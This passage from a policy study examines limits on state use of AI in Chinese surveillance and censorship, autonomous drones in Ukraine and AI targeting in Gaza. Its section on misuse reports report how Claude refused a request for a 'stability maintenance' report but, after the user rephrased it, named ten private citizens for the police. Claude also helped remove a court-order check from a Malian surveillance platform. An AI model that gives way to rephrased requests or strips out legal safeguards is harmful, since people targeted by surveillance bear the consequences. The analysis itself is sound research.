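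Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that AI development is not a race because it has no finish line and the leader's discoveries soon help its rivals. The American company OpenAI said little about its methods when it released its first reasoning model in September 2024, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. If military advantages disappear as quickly, the 5 in the first payoff table is too high. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades, though they think AI knowledge spreads more easily. They also consider whether AI that improves itself could give one country a lasting lead, and they expect diminishing returns to prevent this. If that forecast is wrong, the case for restraint would be much weaker.

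They add that talk of a race can help create one, since each government treats the other's investment as a sign of hostile intent. A model with fixed payoffs misses this effect. Two governments could start in a stag hunt, where each does best by cooperating if the other does too, and then lose the trust they need because of talk about a race.

### What a state gains by dropping its rules

Abiri identifies three assumptions behind the claim that dropping its rules would help a state win a real AI race: that a lead lasts, that rules slow innovation substantially, and that a country that races ahead without rules is safer. Abiri rejects the first because AI spreads so quickly, and disputes the second by citing research on environmental regulation, which has generally found small effects on competitiveness and some innovation in cleaner technology. Abiri also disputes the third, arguing that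 a country without safeguards is more exposed to cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, to biological weapons made by small groups later, and eventually to AI that nobody can control.

Like the argument from military caution, the evidence that pollution rules did little harm to manufacturers supports rules that make AI reliable more than it supports limits on AI that already works. Requiring an officer to examine each target slows an army down by design, and evidence from manufacturing will not reassure commanders who are losing a war.

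## China: AI in policing, censorship and the army

A government that drops its limits on watching its own citizens suffers little of the harm itself, and if it also controls the courts and the press, few people at home can hold it accountable. China is the largest country where this is true. It also has unusually detailed rules on AI, so the question is whether those rules restrict the state or only the companies and people it governs.

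### The Xinjiang platform

Xinjiang, in north-west China, is home to some 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. In late 2016 the government began a campaign of mass detention and political indoctrination there, and according to credible estimates it held up to a million people in camps. One of the campaign's main tools was a surveillance system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. In early 2018 Human Rights Watch obtained the phone app that officers used with the system and had a Berlin security company reverse-engineer it. The Human Rights Watch report *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes what the company found.

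The platform first gathered data from street cameras, some with facial recognition, and from devices that pick up the identifiers of nearby phones and computers. Some checkpoints read people's phones without their knowledge as they walked through. Petrol stations made drivers swipe an identity card before filling up. Officials who visited people's homes entered details such as height, blood type, and religious and political status. The platform linked all of this data to each person's national identity number.

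The platform then looked for anything out of the ordinary. Many of its rules seem to have been simple "if A, then B" rules. For example, if the person buying petrol was not the car's registered owner, the platform flagged it. It also flagged unusual electricity use, phones that had dropped off the network, people who stayed abroad "too long" and people whose relatives had got a new phone number.

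Each flag appeared as a "mission" on an officer's phone. For a high electricity reading, the officer had to find the cause and select it from a menu. The options included renovation, new appliances and "no explanation", the last of which counted as suspicious. Missions could also involve checking whether someone used any of 51 suspect internet tools, such as WhatsApp. The officer then reported whether the police should investigate further. When the platform identified a wanted person at a checkpoint, officers could be instructed through the app to collect information, hold the person for questioning or arrest them immediately.

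One woman told Human Rights Watch that police had found WhatsApp on her husband's phone. He explained that phones came with it in the country where he lived, and she sent a receipt for the phone, but the authorities took him to a camp shortly afterwards. A week after police released another man from detention, he set off an alarm by walking into a shopping mall, and officers advised him to stay at home.

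Human Rights Watch studied only a November 2017 version of the app and could not see how the central system worked. The China Cables, government documents leaked in 2019, provide some of the missing information. They describe officials sending thousands of people to camps in a single week of June 2017 after the platform had flagged them.

It is unclear how much AI the platform used beyond recognising faces and number plates. Much of its power came from the huge number of officials who followed up on what it flagged. An export rule or treaty that covered only advanced AI would probably not have applied to most of the platform.

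Many of these practices seem to have broken Chinese law too. The police may search a phone only while investigating a specific crime, and they must show a warrant. Neither using WhatsApp nor staying abroad for a long time was a crime. But the ministry in charge of the police answered only to the Communist Party, and people had no formal way to find out what the platform held on them. Officials were also under pressure to disregard the legal limits. The app scored how well they completed their tasks, and those who seemed disloyal to the campaign risked detention themselves.

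### Language models in censorship and policing

Since 2023 Chinese agencies have added language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to these older systems. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) traced this change in *The party's AI*, using procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements. They found that AI now does much of the work of online censorship and can delete banned material within seconds. But more than a hundred job advertisements show that companies still want human censors for the political and cultural judgement that software lacks.

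Chinese law makes internet companies censor their own services, which has created a market for censorship tools. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, three of the country's largest technology companies, sell these tools to smaller ones. Chatbot makers have to censor their products too. Ryan and colleagues tested Chinese models on 200 politically sensitive images and found that the models censored pictures as well as text. Research described in Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) suggests that chatbot censorship is getting tighter.

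The government is also pushing courts to use AI, even to recommend verdicts and sentences, which could make it harder for defence lawyers to appeal. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a patent for a system that warns police when an incident starts to develop. If the system misses one, it reviews the recordings to improve future detection. Over the preceding year, companies and institutes across China proposed similar systems that use data from street cameras, noise sensors, social media and social services reports. Patents and proposals are evidence of what sellers think the police want, and some of these systems may never work.

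The AI that police have adopted varies a good deal from place to place, according to Rinaldi and Mei (2026) in *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*. Xi Jinping has centralised authority over internal security, but the bureaucracy that carries out the orders is still fragmented. Rinaldi and Mei see AI as a workaround for this old problem, since AI platforms are supposed to let Beijing see what is going on. Local officials can undermine this by manipulating the data they send up. Systems that profile whole populations also raise false alarms, as in Anastasopoulos and Lian's example.

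AI monitoring is also weak in minority languages, because commercial models handle Uyghur, Tibetan and Mongolian poorly and companies have little reason to improve them for so few customers. The state is therefore paying for its own models, with the stated purpose of monitoring what people say in these languages. A 2026 law on "ethnic unity" gave the state more to police. Lopez tested several models in *The Role of AI in Enforcing China's Ethnic Unity Law* and found that they would still write hate speech on request in Kazakh and Mongolian. Speakers of these languages have some protection until the technology improves.

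### American models and critics abroad

Some of the most direct evidence of how Chinese security agencies use language models comes from two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, because they can see what their users type. Anthropic forbids customers to use its model Claude to profile people without their consent, and OpenAI does not offer its chatbot ChatGPT in China. Chinese officials and contractors have used both products anyway, disguising their location to use ChatGPT.

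Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several operations that the company shut down. A local state security bureau used Claude to write daily briefings on dissidents overseas, asked it for the meeting point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and then wrote a manual on the method. Another operation compiled files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and Taiwanese Presbyterians, and noted what leverage officials might have over each. Such intelligence work had once taken many teams of analysts, but with an AI assistant a single office was producing thousands of investigations a month. Feldstein's argument that AI lets autocrats depend on fewer people seems to apply to analysts as much as to police.

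A third operation tried to recruit informants with access to Uyghur fighters in Syria. The person running it knew no Arabic, so Claude drafted the messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies. The operation looked for people who were short of money or separated from their families, and noted which of them had relatives in Xinjiang. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that a contractor for Chinese state security was responsible.

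Claude stopped some of this work by refusing to help with covert interrogation or to create fake identities on a large scale. In another case it refused to write a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party's term for suppressing unrest, but when the user rephrased the request, it produced a document naming ten private citizens for the police to intercept, question or watch. In a further case Claude complied throughout many sessions.

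Even if a model refuses outright, the user may go elsewhere. In October 2025 a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who had criticised China's treatment of people in Inner Mongolia and soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the same person asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without its help. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) adds that this person's reports mentioned 300 operators in one province and trials of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's open-weight models on local computers. OpenAI could not confirm the claim about the models, but it is plausible.

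The campaign against Takaichi reached almost nobody. None of its YouTube videos had more than four views when OpenAI checked. In nastier operations described in the same reports, operators spread a fake obituary of one dissident with photographs of a gravestone, and posed as American immigration officials to warn a critic that their public statements had broken the law. The reports claimed that some targets had stopped posting.

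Other users wanted help designing surveillance systems. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes one who asked for a proposal for a model that would warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a later request for a system to collect and analyse what "key persons" post online. ChatGPT gave general advice on storing data but none on collecting it.

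Cutting off a customer does not always disable what the customer has already built with a supplier's AI. In Mali, which has a military government, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service that covered about 25 million SIM cards. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but at the operator's request, the consultant removed the court-order check from the part of the software that writes files on individuals. Anthropic banned the account, but this did not affect the platform, which runs on the intelligence service's own computers with a locally installed model.

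Both companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says its cases are the most notable ones, not typical ones. OpenAI describes its mission as building "democratic AI", and it benefits when Americans see Chinese AI as a threat. The quoted requests and the matching posts online are still good evidence that police and state security offices want this technology, but they reveal little about how much those offices use it, because American companies cannot see what officials do with Chinese models.

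### Unrest, police purchases and exports

It is harder to establish whether all this makes protest rarer. The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied this question in *AI-tocracy* (2023), using records of Chinese government contracts and news reports of unrest from the years before language models became common. They found that local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest in their area.

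The police buy facial recognition where they expect trouble, so comparing places with and without it would not show whether it worked. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects how readily people protest but is unrelated to what the police have bought. Weather that favoured protest led to less of it in places that had bought more facial recognition than in places that had bought less. This is decent evidence that the technology suppresses unrest. The main weakness is that the data cover only protests that reached the news, and a government that prevents protests may also prevent reports of them.

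This is compatible with Eddie Yang's finding that repression makes AI censorship less accurate, because the two technologies depend on different data. Repression makes people hide their opinions, which leaves censorship models with less accurate data to learn from, but cameras can still recognise their faces.

The companies that won these contracts went on to develop more software, for private customers as well as the state, and became more likely to export. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) had proposed that surveillance could have this kind of effect because it gives Chinese developers data that their competitors lack, although censorship and political control hold back other kinds of innovation. If the benefit from the data is large, weak privacy protection gives a country an industrial advantage as well as a political one, which makes it harder to persuade its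 government to accept limits.

The same four economists also studied trade in facial recognition. China was more likely than other countries to export it, and autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy it from China, particularly in years when they had unrest at home. Exports of American AI did not follow this pattern, and neither did China's exports of other advanced technology. The timing suggests that demand matters, since Chinese companies have no obvious reason to offer more facial recognition just when a foreign government faces unrest. Demand was hard to separate from supply in the case of armed drones.

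### What the army asks for and what it has

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) does not disclose how far it has deployed AI, so researchers rely mostly on its procurement requests, which show only what it would like to have. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals that the army published in 2023 and 2024. The requests cover command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance and targeting, and CSET's *Summary of "China's Military AI Wish List"* concludes that the army is pursuing AI in every domain of war. They include drone swarms and tools for making deepfakes, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*.

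Counting tenders is also of limited use in measuring how much AI the army buys. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) found 1,617 tenders containing the Chinese words for "smart" or "intelligence" among more than 850,000 procurement records since 2020, or about one in 500. This kind of search can miss AI described in other terms and include "smart" equipment that contains no AI.

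There is some evidence of finished products. The South China Morning Post's *China's growing civilian-defence AI ties will challenge US, report says* reports that a drone maker in Chengdu sold the army a complete combat system. It also reports that hundreds of civilian companies and universities now take part in the army's AI purchases, as one would expect of a dual-use technology. At a parade in September 2025, the army showed uncrewed ground vehicles and autonomous aircraft meant to fly alongside piloted jets, though a parade can't show how well the software works.

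Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records and found work on AI that recognises targets and supports decisions in battle. It could not establish whether suppliers had built all the products. The army and its suppliers also use domestic open-weight models, which they can run without the developer's approval. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a military support vehicle that ran on a DeepSeek model.

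A supplier that wins a contract may not be able to deliver. In February 2026 the army banned Shanxi 100 Trust, an IT company with 266 employees, from bidding for a year for submitting falsified documents. *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026) notes that this offence is common in Chinese military procurement. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) finds that decision-makers in the army increasingly recognise the obstacles to adopting AI and the weaknesses it could create for an enemy to exploit. Horowitz describes similar caution in the American military.

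American controls on chip exports are the firmest outside limit on the Chinese army's AI. The army and its affiliates still seek Nvidia chips, including restricted ones, though Reuters could not tell whether the chips they use were bought before the restrictions began. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* argues from procurement documents that looser controls would help the army develop and use AI. That seems likely, but the controls could at most slow the army down, and they do not affect what it does with the AI it already has.

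The Chinese army wants AI for almost everything and has some of it, but there is little public evidence of how it uses what it has. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so nobody knows which limits its commanders would keep if they were losing a war.

Officially, China supports human control of weapons. In 2018 it told a United Nations meeting that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. But it defined these weapons so narrowly that the ban would cover almost nothing. Among other criteria, a weapon would have to be impossible to stop once started and able to learn in ways that exceeded human expectations. Few generals would want a weapon they could not stop, so China gave up little by supporting the ban, as countries did when they signed the Hague declaration on gas.

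### Whom China's AI rules bind

Companies that offer AI to the Chinese public must register their algorithms and pass a government security assessment before release. Their models may not produce content that incites the "subversion of state power" or harms the national image. A 2025 national standard sets numerical requirements for meeting these rules. According to Ryan and colleagues, developers must exclude any source of training data in which more than 5 percent of the material is illegal or undesirable, check at least 4,000 items from each collection by hand, and test the model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk.

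These limits are much easier to enforce than a voluntary pledge, because a company that ignores them can lose access to the Chinese market. They also show that a non-democratic government can impose detailed limits on AI when it wants to. But they mostly protect the state from its citizens and largely exempt the state. The 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a model that a police bureau runs on its own computers for its own staff.

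Privacy law comes closer to restricting the police. China had no general law on personal data when Human Rights Watch analysed the Xinjiang app, but in 2021 it passed one that covers state bodies. They may process personal data only as far as their legal duties require, and must normally tell the people concerned. But they need not tell anyone if doing so would hinder their work, as it would in most covert surveillance. If they break the law, a higher office or the responsible regulator is responsible for ordering them to correct it, and neither is independent of the party. China's data security law leaves the rules on military data to the Central Military Commission, the party-controlled body that commands the army.

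China has many limits on AI, and it enforces those that serve the party. But limits that would protect people from the police either do not exist or depend on the goodwill of the officials they are meant to restrain. Foreign competition explains little of this. The police and state security offices in these cases were under pressure from superiors who wanted no unrest.

Fear of AI restrains the party to some extent. *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) reports a warning from the Ministry of State Security that cheap, persuasive AI text that passes for human could threaten the party's hold on power. It also reports that the government plans to spread AI through the economy, research and its own offices anyway. A party that worries about machines it cannot control may well keep humans in charge of its weapons and limit what chatbots can say. That worry doesn't protect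 a Uyghur family flagged for an unusual electricity bill, because the system that flags them is working as the party intends.

### Police surveillance in democracies

Democracies use some of the same methods and have helped China to adopt them. Chinese police took the idea of "intelligence-led policing", which puts data at the centre of every decision, from British police forces that had developed it in the 1990s. The American company Thermo Fisher supplied the Xinjiang police with machines for reading DNA while they were building a system to process residents' samples. The New York Times' *China's Security State Sells an A.I. Dream* points out that civil rights groups have criticised the New York police for using tracking technology widely and often without disclosing it, but it calls the scale and sophistication of Chinese surveillance unparalleled. People in China must show national identity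 documents to buy anything from a SIM card to a comedy show ticket.

Ryan and colleagues argue that AI does harm in democracies through neglect and in China by design. But some police forces in democracies keep their tools secret, presumably on purpose. A clearer difference is that people in democracies can challenge the police in court. British police scan crowds with live facial recognition, and in 2020 Ed Bridges, whose face South Wales Police had scanned in Cardiff, won a case against the force in the Court of Appeal. The judges held that the rules left officers too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where. The ruling did not ban the technology, so the police rewrote their rules and kept using it, and in 2025 the British government extended it to more forces. The man who set off the alarm in the Xinjiang shopping mall could not go to court to find out why he was on a list, and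 the police told him that the list changed every day.

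## Autonomous drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine have been testing their plans for military AI in combat since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, whereas China's army has had no recent war in which to test its own. Ukraine is a rare case of a democracy using AI in a war it could lose, although it postponed the elections due in 2023 and 2024 because of martial law. The limit on AI under most pressure in this war is the principle that a person should choose each target.

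### Jamming and two ways around it

Many of the attack drones in this war are small quadcopters with a camera and an explosive charge. The pilot steers by radio and watches the camera feed through goggles, so soldiers call them first-person-view or FPV drones. A jammer breaks the radio link by broadcasting strong noise on the same frequencies. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 report from an American think tank, describes how Russian units protect valuable targets with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres and cover wider areas with larger equipment. Ukrainian jammers often interfere with Ukrainian drones too. Even without jamming, a hill can block the signal, and the picture may reach the pilot two or three seconds late.

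One way to make a drone immune to jamming is to replace its radio with a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind it. The pilot then keeps control until impact. But the cable is heavy, so the drone carries less explosive and can't fly for as long.

The other answer to jamming is software that finishes the attack without the pilot. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a module called Underdog, made by the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics. The pilot flies to within sight of the target, places a cursor over it and locks on. The software then tracks the target through the camera and steers the drone into it, even if the drone loses its link to the pilot. Early modules could take control 400 metres from the target. By the summer of 2025 they could do so from 2,000 metres, far outside the range of a portable jammer. A similar module from another Ukrainian company, The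 Fourth Law, costs $50 to $100.

Jamming gave both armies a strong reason to automate the last stretch of a drone's flight, but they had an alternative. A drone controlled through a fiber-optic cable also works despite jamming and keeps a person in control, though the cable reduces its range and payload.

### Who or what chooses the target

The drones that the two armies have used differ in how much they leave to a person:

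| What the software does | What a person decides | Examples | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers to a target the pilot has marked | The individual target | Bumblebee and Underdog (Ukraine), Molniya (Russia) | Good: both sides use it widely |
| Completes a planned attack if the link fails | The route and the kind of target | Attack on Russian air bases, June 2025 (Ukraine) | The Ukrainian government's account |
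| Searches for targets and picks them itself | Where and when to launch | V2U (Russia), a reported test in 2024 (Ukraine) | Wreckage and video for the V2U, one developer's word for the test |

The Bumblebee drone comes from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Near the occupied village of Borysivka, Russian jammers had stopped two ordinary drones from hitting a warehouse. A Bumblebee crew then locked on to the building, and their drone hit its wall even though they lost the signal during the descent. It is unclear whether the explosion hurt anyone.

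Russia's Molniya, a cheap aircraft made of foam and plywood, works in much the same way. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) reports that it homes in on a moving object that stands out from its background, but does not distinguish a tank from a tractor. Russian manufacturers have claimed more advanced capabilities. ZALA Aero reported that its Lancet drone had hit a fast Ukrainian naval drone, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought a person was probably steering the Lancet. Another company, Kronshtadt, has advertised drone swarms since 2021, but there is no public evidence that it has fielded one.

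In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones to Russian air bases in lorries and said the drones hit 41 aircraft. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN reports the government's claim that drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads activated automatically when they detected a target.

The best evidence of a drone choosing its own targets concerns Russia's V2U. V2Us that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile network modems that an operator could have used to intervene. Those intercepted in October and November had no means of communication but carried an Nvidia computer able to run image-recognition software, so they apparently had to find their targets alone after launch. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* had said that drones with such software still needed an operator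 for tasks like identifying a target. Bondar concludes that Russia has since probably fielded a fully autonomous weapon.

In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled above it and then attacked. V2Us from around that time still carried modems, so an operator may have redirected them.

Ukraine may have gone as far a year earlier. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, told New Scientist about a 2024 test near Bakhmut in which ten quadcopters in "Terminator mode" cut their radio link and attacked whatever they found. He said crews using other drones later saw that the attack had hit a couple of Russian soldiers and a truck. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify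 Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by the government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, says Kokhanovskyy's statements are the only evidence for it.

### Hit rates and numbers

Ukrainian operators told CSIS that FPV drone missions typically succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, and that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent. When software guides the drone over the last stretch to its target, CSIS puts the success rate at around 70 to 80 percent. At that rate, an army would need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

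These figures come from interviews with soldiers and with companies that sell the software, and a strike counts as a success if it lands within a reasonable distance of the target. The Bumblebee's hit rate of over 70 percent comes from a sales pamphlet (DroneXL, 2026). Technicians who work with AI drones told The New York Times that the drones were brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. Both accounts could be true, since a good pilot with a clear link can aim for a tank's weak spot, which the software often misses, but cannot aim once the screen goes blank. One pilot quoted in The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* had hit what looked like a tank some 20 kilometres away, and said the strike would have failed without the software. It seems clear that the software helps when the link fails, but how much is uncertain.

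In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5 percent of the nearly two million drones it acquired that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the army wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance, or about a million drones. NORDA, one of several suppliers, had delivered more than 50,000 modules by the end of 2025. Ukraine probably missed the target by a wide margin, because drones under full human control were still far more common. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, reports that the technology spread to larger fixed-wing drones in 2026, and that from the spring these drones struck supply convoys as far as 240 kilometres behind the front.

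Russia's mass-produced Molniya drones all come with basic homing software. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025, compared with about 400 Lancets, which cost far more. The launch figures don't include how many of these drones used the software or hit anything.

### What limits each side had

The law of armed conflict binds both armies, though no court can make either comply while the fighting lasts. Ukraine also has its own rule, but accounts of it differ. UNITED24 Media writes that defence ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets in the final stage of an interception. Small Wars Journal describes a ban on any use of AI in that stage, which would prohibit what Ukrainian interceptors openly do. UNITED24 Media also says that Ukraine has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons. Bondar, a former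 adviser to the Ukrainian government, told Nover in March 2025 that no regulation limited military AI and that a government white paper was meant to keep it that way (*In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*).

Ukrainian commanders have mostly kept a person in charge of choosing targets, mainly because they did not trust the software. It had once classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian, and although nobody died, the army decided that it could not leave such decisions to a machine. This supports Horowitz's view that armies dislike unreliable weapons, but it also means that the limit may last only until the software improves. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, says that Ukraine is not building fully autonomous weapons and that a person makes the final decision, according to Euromaidan Press. But he also told Reuters that people could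 eventually slow decisions down (Hunder, 2026, *Ukraine’s defence AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*).

The limit has already narrowed. A pilot who locks on from 2,000 metres and then loses the link can't turn the drone away if a child runs into view, as a pilot who steers until impact can. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone takes 72 seconds to cover that distance, long enough for a bus to pull up beside the target.

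Developers have done little to preserve human oversight. Schmidt stresses its importance, but capable programmers could copy and alter many of the cheap Ukrainian systems that include a human override. The Fourth Law has a five-step plan that ends in full autonomy. NORDA co-founder Nazar Bigun said of the technology, "I think we created the monster", but kept working on it because friends were dying in the war. The government also wants more autonomy. Mykhailo Fedorov, now the defence minister, said in 2025 that Ukraine was trying to encourage "every stage" of it.

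Russia published a draft law on AI in March 2026 that would impose strict rules on civilian developers but explicitly exempt defence and security, much as China's rules largely exempt the state. Bondar adds that Russia has continued to develop and deploy the V2U despite civilian casualties. Western export controls and sanctions are meant to restrict Russian weapons, but many components still get through. Investigators identified 705 AI-related components in Russian drones and other uncrewed systems, and more than half came from companies based in the United States. Most were ordinary commercial electronics, which are hard to keep out of any country.

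### Form of government and relative strength

Russia appears to have gone further than Ukraine with autonomous drones, as is usually expected of non-democratic states. It has repeatedly used a drone that seems to choose its own targets, while the only comparable Ukrainian case is an unconfirmed test. But the evidence is uneven, because Ukrainian specialists take Russian drones apart and publish what they find, whereas most of what outsiders know about Ukrainian drones comes from Ukrainian officials, soldiers and manufacturers, who have reasons to stress human control. Ukraine also held back more because its software was unreliable than because of its laws or courts.

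It is also unclear whether the weaker side moved first. Ukraine has the smaller army, and *AI-Driven Army*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, quotes Tsvok calling AI an "asymmetric response to the enemy's numerical advantage". If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, Ukraine was the first to let drones choose human targets in combat, but as far as the public evidence shows, Russia was the first to do so regularly. "Weaker" is also ambiguous, because in early 2025 Ukraine had fewer soldiers but was, in Bondar's view, ahead in software. Fernández Domingos and Han found only weak evidence in their laboratory race that falling behind makes people reckless, and this war adds little to it. Both armies faced heavy jamming, which explains their choices better than their relative strength does.

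Both sides in the war went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. Dasdan cites this as proof that competition overwhelms restraint, but it is weak evidence about limits, since neither side had promised to use only a few drones.

### Defence, accuracy and mistakes

The argument that autonomy is defensive is strongest for interceptors, the small drones Ukraine uses to stop the long-range Shahed attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. Varenikova (2026) reports dozens of AI-assisted interceptions since November 2025, and says that with more autonomy interceptors could launch as soon as radar detects an attack. Shaheds are uncrewed, so autonomy here puts few people at risk. The argument is much weaker for drones that hunt supply vehicles, whose drivers may be civilians. Tsvok told the Associated Press (2026) that adopting AI rapidly was becoming essential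 to Ukraine's survival. That may justify taking risks with new weapons, but the law of armed conflict protects civilians equally, whichever side is defending itself.

Supporters also argue that drones are more precise than the alternatives. Schmidt, who supplies drones, says in Noema's *The Warfare Of The Future Is Already Here* that artillery flattening a city block is far worse than a $500 drone flying through a single window. The drones in his example had trained operators, so it supports precision more than autonomy. Still, if a person has chosen a lawful target, bystanders may well be safer when software guides the drone to it than when jamming makes the drone crash somewhere else or an exhausted pilot misjudges the approach.

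A drone that chooses its own targets should be judged by how often it picks one that a careful soldier would have spared, a figure armies have little reason to publish. Hit rates don't measure this, because a drone could hit 80 percent of what it aims at and still aim at the wrong people. ZIR, a Ukrainian targeting kit, can recognise infantry, trucks, minivans and civilian cars. Soldiers do travel in ordinary vans, but a drone could recognise a van without detecting who is inside, or a soldier without detecting an attempt to surrender. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone could make an error on the way and endanger civilians or its own side.

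Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that human approval is an illusion, because operators feel pressure to defer to the machine. This is a fair worry about software that suggests targets, but it applies less when a pilot finds the target before letting the software steer.

It can also be hard to establish who was responsible for a mistake. Commanders are still legally responsible for the weapons they use, but a drone without a data link may leave no video and no operator's log. After the reported Ukrainian test, even the people who had launched the drones had to send others to find out whom the drones had hit.

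The technology may also spread to other wars. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and people linked to the cartels later reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn how to fly attack drones. Kempkey and colleagues point out that human skill, rather than AI, has spread this way so far. But autonomous guidance replaces much of that skill. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use it in 30 minutes to a day, so an armed group that obtained a $100 module would have less need to send anyone to Ukraine for training.

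## Target selection with AI in Gaza and Iran

Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran used AI to draw up lists of people and places to attack. This is an earlier stage than the one disputed in Ukraine, where the question is whether software may pick a target during the last minutes of a drone's flight. A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover such decision-support systems, but two other limits applied. The law of armed conflict requires an attacker to do everything feasible to check that a target is military, and both armies still say that a person decides on every strike. People involved in the targeting, however, describe very little checking.

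### From surveillance data to an approved target

The Israeli army gathers phone records and other surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reported that a system of that name used the data to score almost every resident from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a fighter for Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

Human Rights Watch (2024) thinks that Lavender probably uses a method called positive unlabelled learning. Developers give the algorithm data on people whom the army already considers militants and on a much larger population whose status nobody has checked. The algorithm finds traits that the known militants share and scores everyone else by how closely they match. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples of such traits, including belonging to a WhatsApp group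 with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses, though civilians in a war zone do these things too.

Officers then choose a threshold, and anyone who scores above it can become a target. A lower threshold produces more names, but a larger share of them are mistakes. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe the same trade-off for a regime looking for its opponents.

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other physical targets. According to The Jerusalem Post, its algorithms analyse intercepted communications, satellite footage and social networks and produce coordinates for tunnels, rockets and other military targets. An intelligence analyst vets each suggestion, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a "target bank". Before a strike, an operational commander weighs the target's military value against the expected harm to civilians. *Israel's Targeting AI*,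 published by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the army's stated goal is a "complete match" between the system's recommendation and the analyst's.

A third tool, "Where's Daddy?", tracks phones and alerts officers when a marked person arrives somewhere, often their family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool that does this, but could not confirm how it works.

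### What six intelligence officers said

+972, an Israeli-Palestinian magazine, based its account on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, most of them junior. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90 percent had links to Hamas. The officers said the army then let them act on Lavender's lists without looking at the intelligence behind each name.

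One senior officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to make sure it was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. The army struck many of these men at home at night, with unguided bombs that could bring down the whole house, because it did not want to use precise ones on junior fighters. Two of the officers said the army permitted killing up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. For a senior commander, it sometimes accepted more than 100 civilian deaths.

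If one name in ten was wrong, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people with no link to Hamas. The number of people wrongly listed could have been higher, because the sample checked for any link to Hamas, while the law allows someone to be targeted only if they belong to its armed wing or are taking part in the fighting. A person who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the examples of Hamas operatives used to train it included civil defence workers. On days when officers ran short of targets, they lowered the threshold for listing someone, and the sample's error rate would not apply to the names this added.

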